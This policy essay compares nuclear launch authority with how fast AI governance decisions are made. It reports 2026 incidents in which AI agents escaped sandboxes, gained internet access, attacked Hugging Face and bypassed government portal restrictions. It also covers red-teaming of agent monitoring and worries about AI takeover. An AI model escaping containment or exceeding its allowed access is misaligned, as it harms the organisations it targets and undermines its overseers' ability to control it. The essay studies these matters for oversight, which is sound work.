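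Officially, American policy does not rely on launching before incoming warheads land. Blair argues that practice is different, because exercises still push the president to decide within minutes. Blair would scrap the silo missiles, while William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would take them off high alert. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that if the missiles were taken off alert, their guidance systems might not restart reliably, and two rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Scrapping the missiles would avoid both problems.

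In a study requested by Congress, Chambers and colleagues argue for keeping the option of a quick launch. They think it helps deter Russia, which could never be sure of destroying the missiles on the ground. Instead of removing that option, they would improve warning, make the forces and communications harder to destroy, and train senior advisers, many of whom have barely practised for this decision. Their argument is reasonable if the chance of a mistaken launch is tiny, but nobody can measure that chance well.

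Countries can also give each other notice of missile tests, so that warning crews have fewer ambiguous launches to interpret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), by May 2026 the five main nuclear powers had not agreed to an American proposal that they do this, and China reportedly gave little notice of a submarine missile test that July. On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Negotiations like these, and decisions about whether to keep silo missiles, take years, so legislatures and the public have time to influence them.

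### Who should approve a first strike?

Retaliation doesn't always have to be immediate. If an enemy used one nuclear weapon against an American ally, Chambers and colleagues think the president might have hours or days to respond. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first can face almost no time pressure, unless an enemy attack seems imminent.

The president can still order a first strike without anyone else's consent. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received such an order without warning would ask questions, bring in advisers and refuse to carry it out if it was illegal. Weaver worries more about an erratic president during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is legal. Blair doubts that refusal would work, since the Pentagon normally sends the order straight to the launch crews, and senior commanders could not stop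 it in time.

In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, improvised a safeguard by telling officers to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The officers had no duty to obey that instruction. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, argue that a system that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and weakens civilian control.

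Congress has considered stricter rules for decades. Whitlark (2019), who urges caution about such laws, notes that Senator William Fulbright tried in 1972 to require a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons. A current bill, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would ban federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

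The bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, showed no action on it since January 22, 2025, when it went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The House version had been in committee since January 23. Senator Ed Markey, who sponsored the Senate bill, also drafted it as an amendment to the 2026 defence bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

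Its definition of first use could also cause trouble. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike had already taken place against the United States or an ally. Either official might be unreachable. Read literally, the definition could also forbid the president to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. Those who want to end launch under attack might welcome such a restriction, but they should argue for it openly.

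Betts and Waxman would add two officials to the process instead of Congress. The defence secretary would certify that a first-use order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This would guard against hackers as well as reckless presidents, and officers would have firm legal grounds to refuse an uncertified order. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would similarly require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal.

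Critics of these proposals worry about delay and deterrence. Blair thinks Congress might take too long to approve a strike if North Korea seemed about to launch. Betts and Waxman reply that their certificates would not apply during an enemy attack, but Knight-Boyle objects that officials might then have to argue about whether an attack was under way. Knight-Boyle also questions whether unelected officials should be able to block an elected president, and whether someone the president appointed would dare to.

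In the delay inequality, the harm from waiting depends on the scenario. Delaying an unprovoked strike by an hour does almost no harm, while a mistake could kill millions, so even a small improvement in judgement justifies the delay. When an enemy is about to fire, an hour's delay could mean losing a city. A single rule for all first strikes will therefore be too loose for the first case or too strict for the second.

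Some reforms would cause no delay in a crisis. Blair proposes that the defence secretary regularly brief congressional leaders on war plans, so they could object before a conflict begins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* suggests a full legal and policy review of every pre-planned option. Both reforms would involve only a few more officials and politicians. Congressional leaders do answer to voters, but they have seldom used the influence they already have. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) hearing on launch authority was the first by either chamber's foreign affairs committee in 41 years.

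### Guardians and consent

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had handed nuclear strategy to what Plato called guardians, a small group who rule because they supposedly know best. Dahl held that guardians would need moral understanding, a commitment to the public good and technical knowledge. Nuclear specialists have technical knowledge, but they can't work out from it how many lives a war aim is worth. Even their technical knowledge is limited, since nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

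Dahl accepted that a democracy can delegate decisions to experts, but he warned that citizens can come to know so little about those decisions that they can no longer take the power back. He suggested that citizens chosen by lot could study such questions and advise on them. Unlike Plato's guardians, the president is elected, as defenders of the present system can fairly point out. But voters rarely hear candidates discuss nuclear plans, so elections are a weak check on them. Dahl's argument supports more public control over the president's written guidance, but it is no help once missiles are in the air.

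Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a conventional war needs consent twice, first from the legislature that declares it and then from the many citizens who have to fight it. Soldiers can desert or refuse, which makes an unpopular war hard to continue. A nuclear war needs neither the legislature's consent nor the citizens'. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five two-person crews, and Knight-Boyle explains that two crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping a launch. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that countries must dismantle them.

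Scarry's account probably overstates how much consent conventional war involves, since governments have sent millions of conscripts to fight under threat of prison or execution. Congress has also funded the nuclear arsenal every year, and voters could have elected people who opposed it. That is some evidence that the public consented to having the weapons, but not to a particular strike. If deterrence has prevented a major war, disarmament might also expose people to a danger they never agreed to. Knight-Boyle doesn't rely on Scarry's theory of consent but also favours eliminating nuclear weapons, because sole authority is very dangerous even though it may be the best available way to control them while they exist.

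### What public campaigns changed

The public has influenced nuclear policy most clearly on testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In St Louis, scientists and other residents collected baby teeth and showed that radioactive strontium from the tests was building up in them. Tens of thousands of American women protested in November 1961. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

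Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the test ban treaty to protesters and to the chemist Linus Pauling, who had organised a petition among scientists. But protest had not stopped the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1961, or the United States from following. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement. A ban on atmospheric tests was easier to agree on than a complete ban, because each side could detect violations without inspecting the other's territory.

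The treaty ended most of the fallout that had frightened parents, but it left the nuclear powers free to test underground, which they did for decades. Public pressure therefore probably helped to end the visible harm but did little to slow the arms race. The treaty also came nine years after the accident in the Pacific.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s demanded that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters approved the proposal in most of the states that held referendums on it in 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but no freeze followed. President Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in 1984, but historians disagree about how much the campaign influenced him, and later arms treaties also depended on a new Soviet leader.

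### Is the public more cautious?

These campaigns might suggest that ordinary people are more reluctant than officials to use nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), tested whether Americans had developed strong moral objections to using them. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship, Congress had declared war, and the president could either send troops to Tehran or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

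In one version of the survey, respondents chose between an invasion of Iran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Sagan and Valentino's *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56% preferred the nuclear strike. When other respondents read about a conventional bombing that would kill the same number of civilians, 67% preferred it to the invasion, so the nuclear weapon put off some people but not most. In another version, the bomb would kill 2 million civilians. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half still preferred it and 59% said they would approve if the president used it.

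Other studies mostly agree. An earlier experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and people's answers depended largely on the weapons' military usefulness. National Affairs' *Trigger Warning* summarises a 2024 experiment in which support for nuclear strikes was high even when foreign countries launched them. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that most people know and think little about nuclear weapons, and warns that avoiding their use may depend on leaders' restraint.

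Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that such experiments use made-up scenarios without real political stakes. People may respond more casually when nobody will act on their answers. The Iran scenario also offered only two options, one of which was designed to have serious drawbacks. A real president could negotiate, wait or fight a more limited war, and a real panel could ask about those alternatives.

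Survey answers can also change. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, studied how people respond to conflicting arguments about nuclear use, and argue that some messages against it work better than others. A panel that had days to discuss the Iranian scenario might therefore be more cautious than the survey respondents, or it might follow whoever wrote the most persuasive briefing.

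Americans can be uneasy about the launch system and still support a strike. In a 2023 survey that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. People who campaigned against nuclear testing were often trying to protect their own children, but the people who would die in the Iranian scenario were foreigners, whom a national panel might neglect. To weigh those deaths properly, a panel will need to include people from the countries at risk, or at least call them as witnesses.

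## AI decisions made in seconds, days or weeks

A company may have even less time to stop an AI model than a president has to answer a missile warning, but its choice is easier because stopping a research model, unlike launching missiles, can be reversed. If the alarm was false, the company can restart the model and has lost only some computing time. It can therefore stop the model before anyone knows what is happening and investigate afterwards. Restarting or releasing a model is seldom as urgent, although in 2026 companies mostly made those decisions alone too.

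| Decision in 2026 | Time taken | Interim rule | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a research model at OpenAI | 35 seconds once somebody decides | Stop unless staff can rule out a breach within 30 minutes | Monitoring software and staff on call |
| Pausing and restarting OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | No training, evaluation or use of tools | OpenAI |
| Releasing Anthropic's Mythos-class models | About two months | Use by selected organisations only | Anthropic |
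| Declaring that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI research | No fixed deadline | Research continues | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under its policy |

### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research models while they run and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the delay occurs because the servers briefly store the results of permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to give a program its own way to stop. If Control Room fails, the most capable models' output also stops.

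The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model, and reaching that decision can take much longer. On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

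OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives staff who receive a highest-priority alert 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert had that priority, the run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

The rule is sensible because people must justify continuing rather than stopping. Suppose ignoring a real breach causes 100 units of harm and a needless stop causes 1. Staff should then stop the model whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1/101, or about 1%.

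Outsiders cannot take part in a decision made in seconds, but legislators and citizens can help set its terms by authorising it in advance. They could require a working off switch, specify how sure staff must be before they let a model continue, and decide who outside the company may order a stop. Inspectors could then test the switch with unannounced drills. Secrecy is a weak reason not to review the results, because a company can publish the number of stops and false alarms and the time from alert to shutdown without helping an attacker. OpenAI published those times for the September incident within a week.

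Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. Stopping a model that customers use would also interrupt their work, so a false alarm would do more harm. No one can centrally shut down a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its condition for restarting, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), was that it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further against attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

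This was OpenAI's second pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The first came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI announced better security in August, and Kahn reasonably takes the September incident as a sign that the improvements were insufficient.

OpenAI needed to stop the models quickly, but restarting them wasn't urgent. The company set the condition for restarting and itself judged whether that condition was met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The public learned of the pause on September 25. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, shows that OpenAI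 announced the October 1 restart only on October 23, so nobody outside the company could object to it for three weeks.

Federal officials showed little interest in making the decision themselves. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI told Condon's news agency that it expected to pause again as AI develops, so the question of who approves a restart will recur.

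An outside test before the restart would have been feasible, since outsiders can find gaps within weeks if a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported new weaknesses on October 22. Their findings don't show that the October fixes were inadequate, because METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes the monitoring as it stood on July 21.

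In the earlier worked example, holding a model back caused a loss of 0.5 units a month. Waiting three more weeks for the test would lose about 0.35 units, so it would be worthwhile if the test lowered the chance of a 100-unit mistake by more than about 0.35 percentage points. The testers would also need safety documentation to examine. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. A law could require companies to give that documentation to a tester the government has chosen.

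A citizens' panel could not have judged the fix, and even a pre-recruited panel needs about three weekends. But it could have decided in advance what a company owes the public after losing control of a model, including how soon it must tell the people affected. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026 and that the authorities did not hear about it until September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

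OpenAI also controls much of what everyone else learns about its safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process the company introduced in September for staff to report safety issues. Disagreements about whether to publish an incident go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI's own leaders, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026).

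Public institutions played a larger role before and after the pause than during it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's transparency law and the European code. In November, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments. The state asked for a court order requiring safeguards, which could bind the company next time. But the suit came about seven weeks after training had restarted.

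### Two months for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model that it considered unusually good at hacking, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

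The restriction gave defenders a head start. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If competitors had stayed on the trend, Anthropic could have kept the restriction for several more months before similar abilities became available elsewhere. But the lead may have been shorter, since OpenAI announced within five months that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for hacking, although the two companies' tests aren't directly comparable.

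More time would have helped only if people had used it to repair software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore fixed, though the list may be missing some repairs. Anthropic's AI would have found more flaws in another two months of restricted access, but money and staff for overworked maintainers might have protected more people.

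Anthropic also chose who got the head start. A hospital or small software project outside the programme had to rely on repairs that others made. Anthropic had to leave some defenders out, because giving the model to all of them would also have given it to many attackers. The choice raises questions of fairness, such as whether hospitals should come before banks and whether foreign users deserve equal protection.

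The public could have advised on this choice in time. A panel whose members were already recruited could have reported in about a month, halfway through the restriction. It would not have needed details of any unrepaired flaw, and its existence would have revealed nothing new because Anthropic had already announced the model. A ranking of sectors would also apply to the next such model, with little further delay.

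It is harder to let a lay panel decide whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for general release, because the answer depends on tests that might show users how to get around the filters. A public authority could have reviewed those tests in confidence, but American officials stepped in only after Anthropic had acted.

### Declaring that a threshold has been met

Anthropic's November declaration had no obvious deadline. It was based on expected future models and the company's "overall rate of progress," not on what current models had done. Safeguards based on expectations can start earlier than those based on observations, which gives everyone more time. But expectations are harder to check because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

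Research continued while Anthropic decided, so safeguards that depended on the declaration could start late. The company also had to make a judgement that would add to its own duties. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty about Astra, but when it determined on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking abilities, it immediately required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. That is a better interim rule, because it tightens safeguards while the evidence is still incomplete. However, the public did not hear about it until 11 days later.

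METR had more evidence than any other outsider. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before Anthropic's declaration, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is very close to the doubled rate in Anthropic's threshold. But well-specified tasks are only part of AI progress, so someone could accept METR's estimate and still doubt that Anthropic had observed everything the threshold requires.

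Readers can't settle this from the published assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that its release could speed up other developers. Publishing it could be dangerous, since a method for automating research might help a company with weaker safeguards, but the evidence is also commercially valuable.

Productivity gains from AI are hard to estimate from public figures alone. In July Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the gain at Anthropic from what the company had published, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with the modelling. Part of the difficulty is that code is easier to count than research. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous. If the other half takes as long as before, the researcher still needs half the original time to finish a project. Estimates therefore depend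 heavily on how much AI can speed up the remaining work, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

A company can also keep information secret by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it. When Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted version and commented on what the company had removed. Anthropic's February report on automated research contained no specific redactions, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An outside check on redactions therefore needs to cover what a company left out of the report as well as what it redacted.

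Review by an evaluator still exposed a weakness that publication alone would not have. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and how the questions were framed, among other problems.

The November declaration reached the public in a document meant for investors. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes a warning from the company's filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify." Investors can respond to such a warning by not buying shares, but people who bear the risk without owning shares have no equivalent choice.

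### Can evaluators stand in for the public?

Companies have answered some of these complaints by letting evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, describes access similar to an employee's for six METR staff and compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four embedded assessors also publish independently, within a scope agreed with the company, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

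These terms are better than a company evaluating itself. METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests that access has not made it timid. Although METR is a nonprofit that depends on companies for access, it now appears to be much better funded than the US government's AI testing centre, which does similar work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, though it may spend them over several years, while Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year.

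AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what they may see. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a public authority, and a bank can't refuse them because it dislikes their last report. An AI evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid disputing a redaction, even if the company makes no threats. A company might also negotiate a scope that covers only the risks it manages well.

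Even a fully independent evaluator would lack a mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. METR may be right that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but that doesn't settle whether the risk was worth taking, or whether people in other countries would accept it for benefits that go mainly to the company's customers. Evaluators can give the public much better facts, and they could take direction from citizens on which questions to ask.

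### Who should be able to order a stop?

Developers have a strong claim to the fastest decisions. They see the alerts first, they know which systems a model can reach, and in 2026 they sometimes acted against their commercial interests. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. In September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. A regulator that relied on published documents would probably have noticed the problem much later, if at all.

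But leaving the decision to each developer produces inconsistent results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, while Anthropic said its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but the public had no good way to check. The commitments are also partly voluntary. After the July incident, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were asking whether OpenAI's models had already crossed the line at which the company had promised, in its framework, to halt development.

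Competition makes restraint harder to sustain, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, sees a drawback in holding back alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants all frontier developers to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It hasn't yet said where the first threshold would be or what would count as passing. In another statement, OpenAI promised to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support."

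Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a coordinated pause with staff in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that rival companies may struggle to agree on a voluntary one. TechSpot reports that calls by Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government can order a pause that competitors might not be allowed to arrange themselves, and it can include companies that would not volunteer.

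OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models before release and to support independent assessment. The disagreement over government's role is largely about how much those institutions could compel developers to do.

Kornbluh, who writes the AI Accountability Project newsletter, wants them to compel a great deal. Her November proposal combines ideas from several American politicians, and the parts would work at different speeds:

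- For emergencies, developers would have to keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. An expert report that California's governor commissioned would make them prove it works and let the state order a dangerous model shut down.
- Before a release or broad internal use, testers whom the government had assigned would check the model. State-licensed auditors would watch the largest companies continuously.
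- Over a longer period, technical and national security agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards for each, with a six-month deadline.
- Afterwards, citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, and companies could be liable for foreseeable harm.

Most of the speed would come from deciding things beforehand. Kornbluh also wants default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it set dates after which certain wastes could not go to landfill untreated unless regulators acted. Kornbluh's approach is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's earlier proposal to let developers release a model without penalty if the government's evaluation was late.

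Her evidence that self-regulation has failed is stronger than the evidence that these replacements would succeed. A ban on AI improving itself, one of her proposals, would have the same measurement problem as Anthropic's threshold, with larger penalties for getting it wrong. Citizens' lawsuits mainly review decisions after the fact because they can take years, although a court can issue a temporary order much sooner. The plan also lets technical and security experts choose the hazard levels and safeguards without asking the public how much risk it will accept, even though six months would be enough time to ask.

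An agency that can act quickly can also misuse its power or decline to use it. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has let the President dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. A president who opposed any restraint could therefore tell an agency not to act, and one with a grudge against a company could have the agency target it. Emergency orders that expire within days unless a court renews them would limit such targeting. Kornbluh's best safeguard against inaction is to write specific duties and automatic defaults into the law, so that some protection applies even when the agency does nothing.

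## AI decisions that can wait for months

Nobody has to decide overnight how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, but companies are deciding in the meantime. In October 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade. The first objection is plainly right. Surveys give some support to the second, though less than their headline figures suggest.

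A government could ask the public how much catastrophic risk to accept, where to draw red lines, how fast frontier development should go, and what emergency powers to grant in advance.

| Decision | Decision window | Reversibility | Need for secrecy | Dependence on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable catastrophic risk | Months, because no single release depends on it. Companies apply their own tolerance until then | High for the figure itself. Nobody can undo a disaster that a loose figure allowed | Very low, because the question concerns no particular model | Very high. Evidence describes the risks and benefits but can't weigh them |
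| Red lines | Months for abilities that models still lack. For some kinds of hacking it is already late | High for a line that proves too strict. Nobody can recall published weights that crossed a line drawn too late | Low, because a rule can name an ability without explaining how to achieve it | High, though experts must say whether anyone can test for the ability |
| Pace of development | Perhaps six to twelve months | Partial. A government can lift a speed limit but may not recover a lost lead | Moderate, because the answer depends on unreleased models and on what rivals are doing | Mixed. People must weigh delayed benefits against danger, but also need facts about rivals and safety research |
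| Emergency powers | Any time before the emergency, whose date nobody knows | High if the powers expire and someone else must renew them, low otherwise | Low for triggers and limits, high for methods of detecting and containing a model | High for who may act and within what limits, lower for the trigger |

Decisions that can wait for months still need to start early, because those months are the time available to finish them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents, no better behaved than those that attacked Hugging Face in July but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a worry rather than a calculated forecast, but others share it. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warning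 of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover over a similar period.

Decisions about risk tolerance and emergency powers suit public deliberation best because a provisional rule can apply while the public deliberates. A government could adopt a risk limit from another industry and let an assembly revise it. It could also pass short-lived emergency powers and consult people before renewing them, much as New Zealand took submissions on its Covid law after passing it. Decisions about the pace of development are harder to defer, because letting companies continue at full speed during the deliberation largely decides the question.

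Red lines fall somewhere in between. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed five. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them. They would rule out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of this. OpenAI's Astra arguably has the hacking ability already. A company could stay within the line on self-improvement by approving each step of its automated research, even as progress accelerates. Ordinary people are well able to debate whether human approval is enough.

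### Who should set thresholds, according to experts

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is the most direct evidence on who specialists think should decide. In September and October 2024, 166 of the 379 invited experts rated their agreement with 98 statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most of the invitations went to an expert network run by the OECD. About 125 people answered the questions on who should set thresholds and who should contribute to them.

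| Who should set thresholds | Mean score | Who should provide input | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 | AI companies | 1.12 |
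| AI companies alone | −1.43 | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | | The public | 0.66 |

The least popular of the 98 statements was that thresholds should be left to the companies, although that is roughly how the system works. The experts preferred a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society groups and affected people. Such a panel brings together organised interests, unlike a group of citizens chosen by lottery.

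The public scored lowest of the six sources of input, but its score was still positive. Some participants warned that people without technical knowledge might have little useful to say. That concern is fair when the task is writing a capability threshold, but much weaker when it is choosing how much risk to accept. The question didn't separate these tasks, so an expert who wanted the public to choose the risk tolerance and specialists to do the rest could have given a lukewarm answer.

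The experts also had no strong favourite among the ways of setting a risk limit. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. The experts were neutral (−0.02) about inferring a limit from the risks people take in everyday life, such as driving. That method uses public preferences without asking people about them, and it treats a risk that people choose like one that a company imposes on them.

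Experts outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70) that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, while those inside it were close to neutral (−0.08). If companies set capability thresholds some other way, their frameworks could include a risk limit chosen by a citizens' assembly without it changing any decision about a model. A law that lets the public set a risk limit therefore also has to require companies to show how their capability thresholds keep risk below it.

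From July to October 2024, the OECD's website hosted a consultation with six questions that anyone could answer after logging in. Only 45 people took part, including at least three who also answered the expert survey. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. The 45 participants recommended 79 papers and other resources, so most of them probably already worked on the subject. An open invitation on a specialist website is a good way to collect technical comments, but it shows very little about what the wider public wants.

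### How safe people want AI to be

Surveys suggest that the public wants AI to be much safer than it is. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, in which 94% expected AI to match or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation and only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

Noetel, a psychologist who favours stronger regulation, compares this expectation with forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. The risk of death on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million, and Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier. But the multiplier depends on how many flights a person takes a year. A 2% chance of catastrophe spread over 75 years is about 1 in 3,750 a year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is 4,000 times the yearly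 risk for somebody who takes two flights a year, but only 800 times the risk for somebody who takes ten. Both gaps are so large that the exact figure matters little to the argument.

It is less clear that 94% of Australians have chosen a specific level of risk. Most people know that flying is safe, so "as safe as flying" is an easy standard to endorse, but few could say whether it means one death in a million flights or one in 30 million. People's answers about catastrophes may be as insensitive to the odds as the answers in the electric shock experiment that Sunstein cites.

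The questions about trade-offs are more informative. Four in five respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

That last answer looks odd if people care only about living longer. Somebody who expects to live another 40 years would lose an average of 0.4 years from a 1% chance of death now, but would gain 20. People who refuse may be thinking of their grandchildren, or may consider human extinction far worse than the sum of individual deaths. They might also distrust the offer, or hear the word "catastrophic" and ignore the 1%. A government should respect the first two reasons, which are values, and try to correct the last, which is an error.

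Researchers could tell these apart by varying the numbers. They could offer some respondents a cut from 5% to 0.5% and others a cut from 5% to 4.5%. If both groups supported the ten-year delay equally, the probabilities would have had little influence. An assembly could also show members where their answers conflict and let them reconsider.

### The 2026 polls on pace

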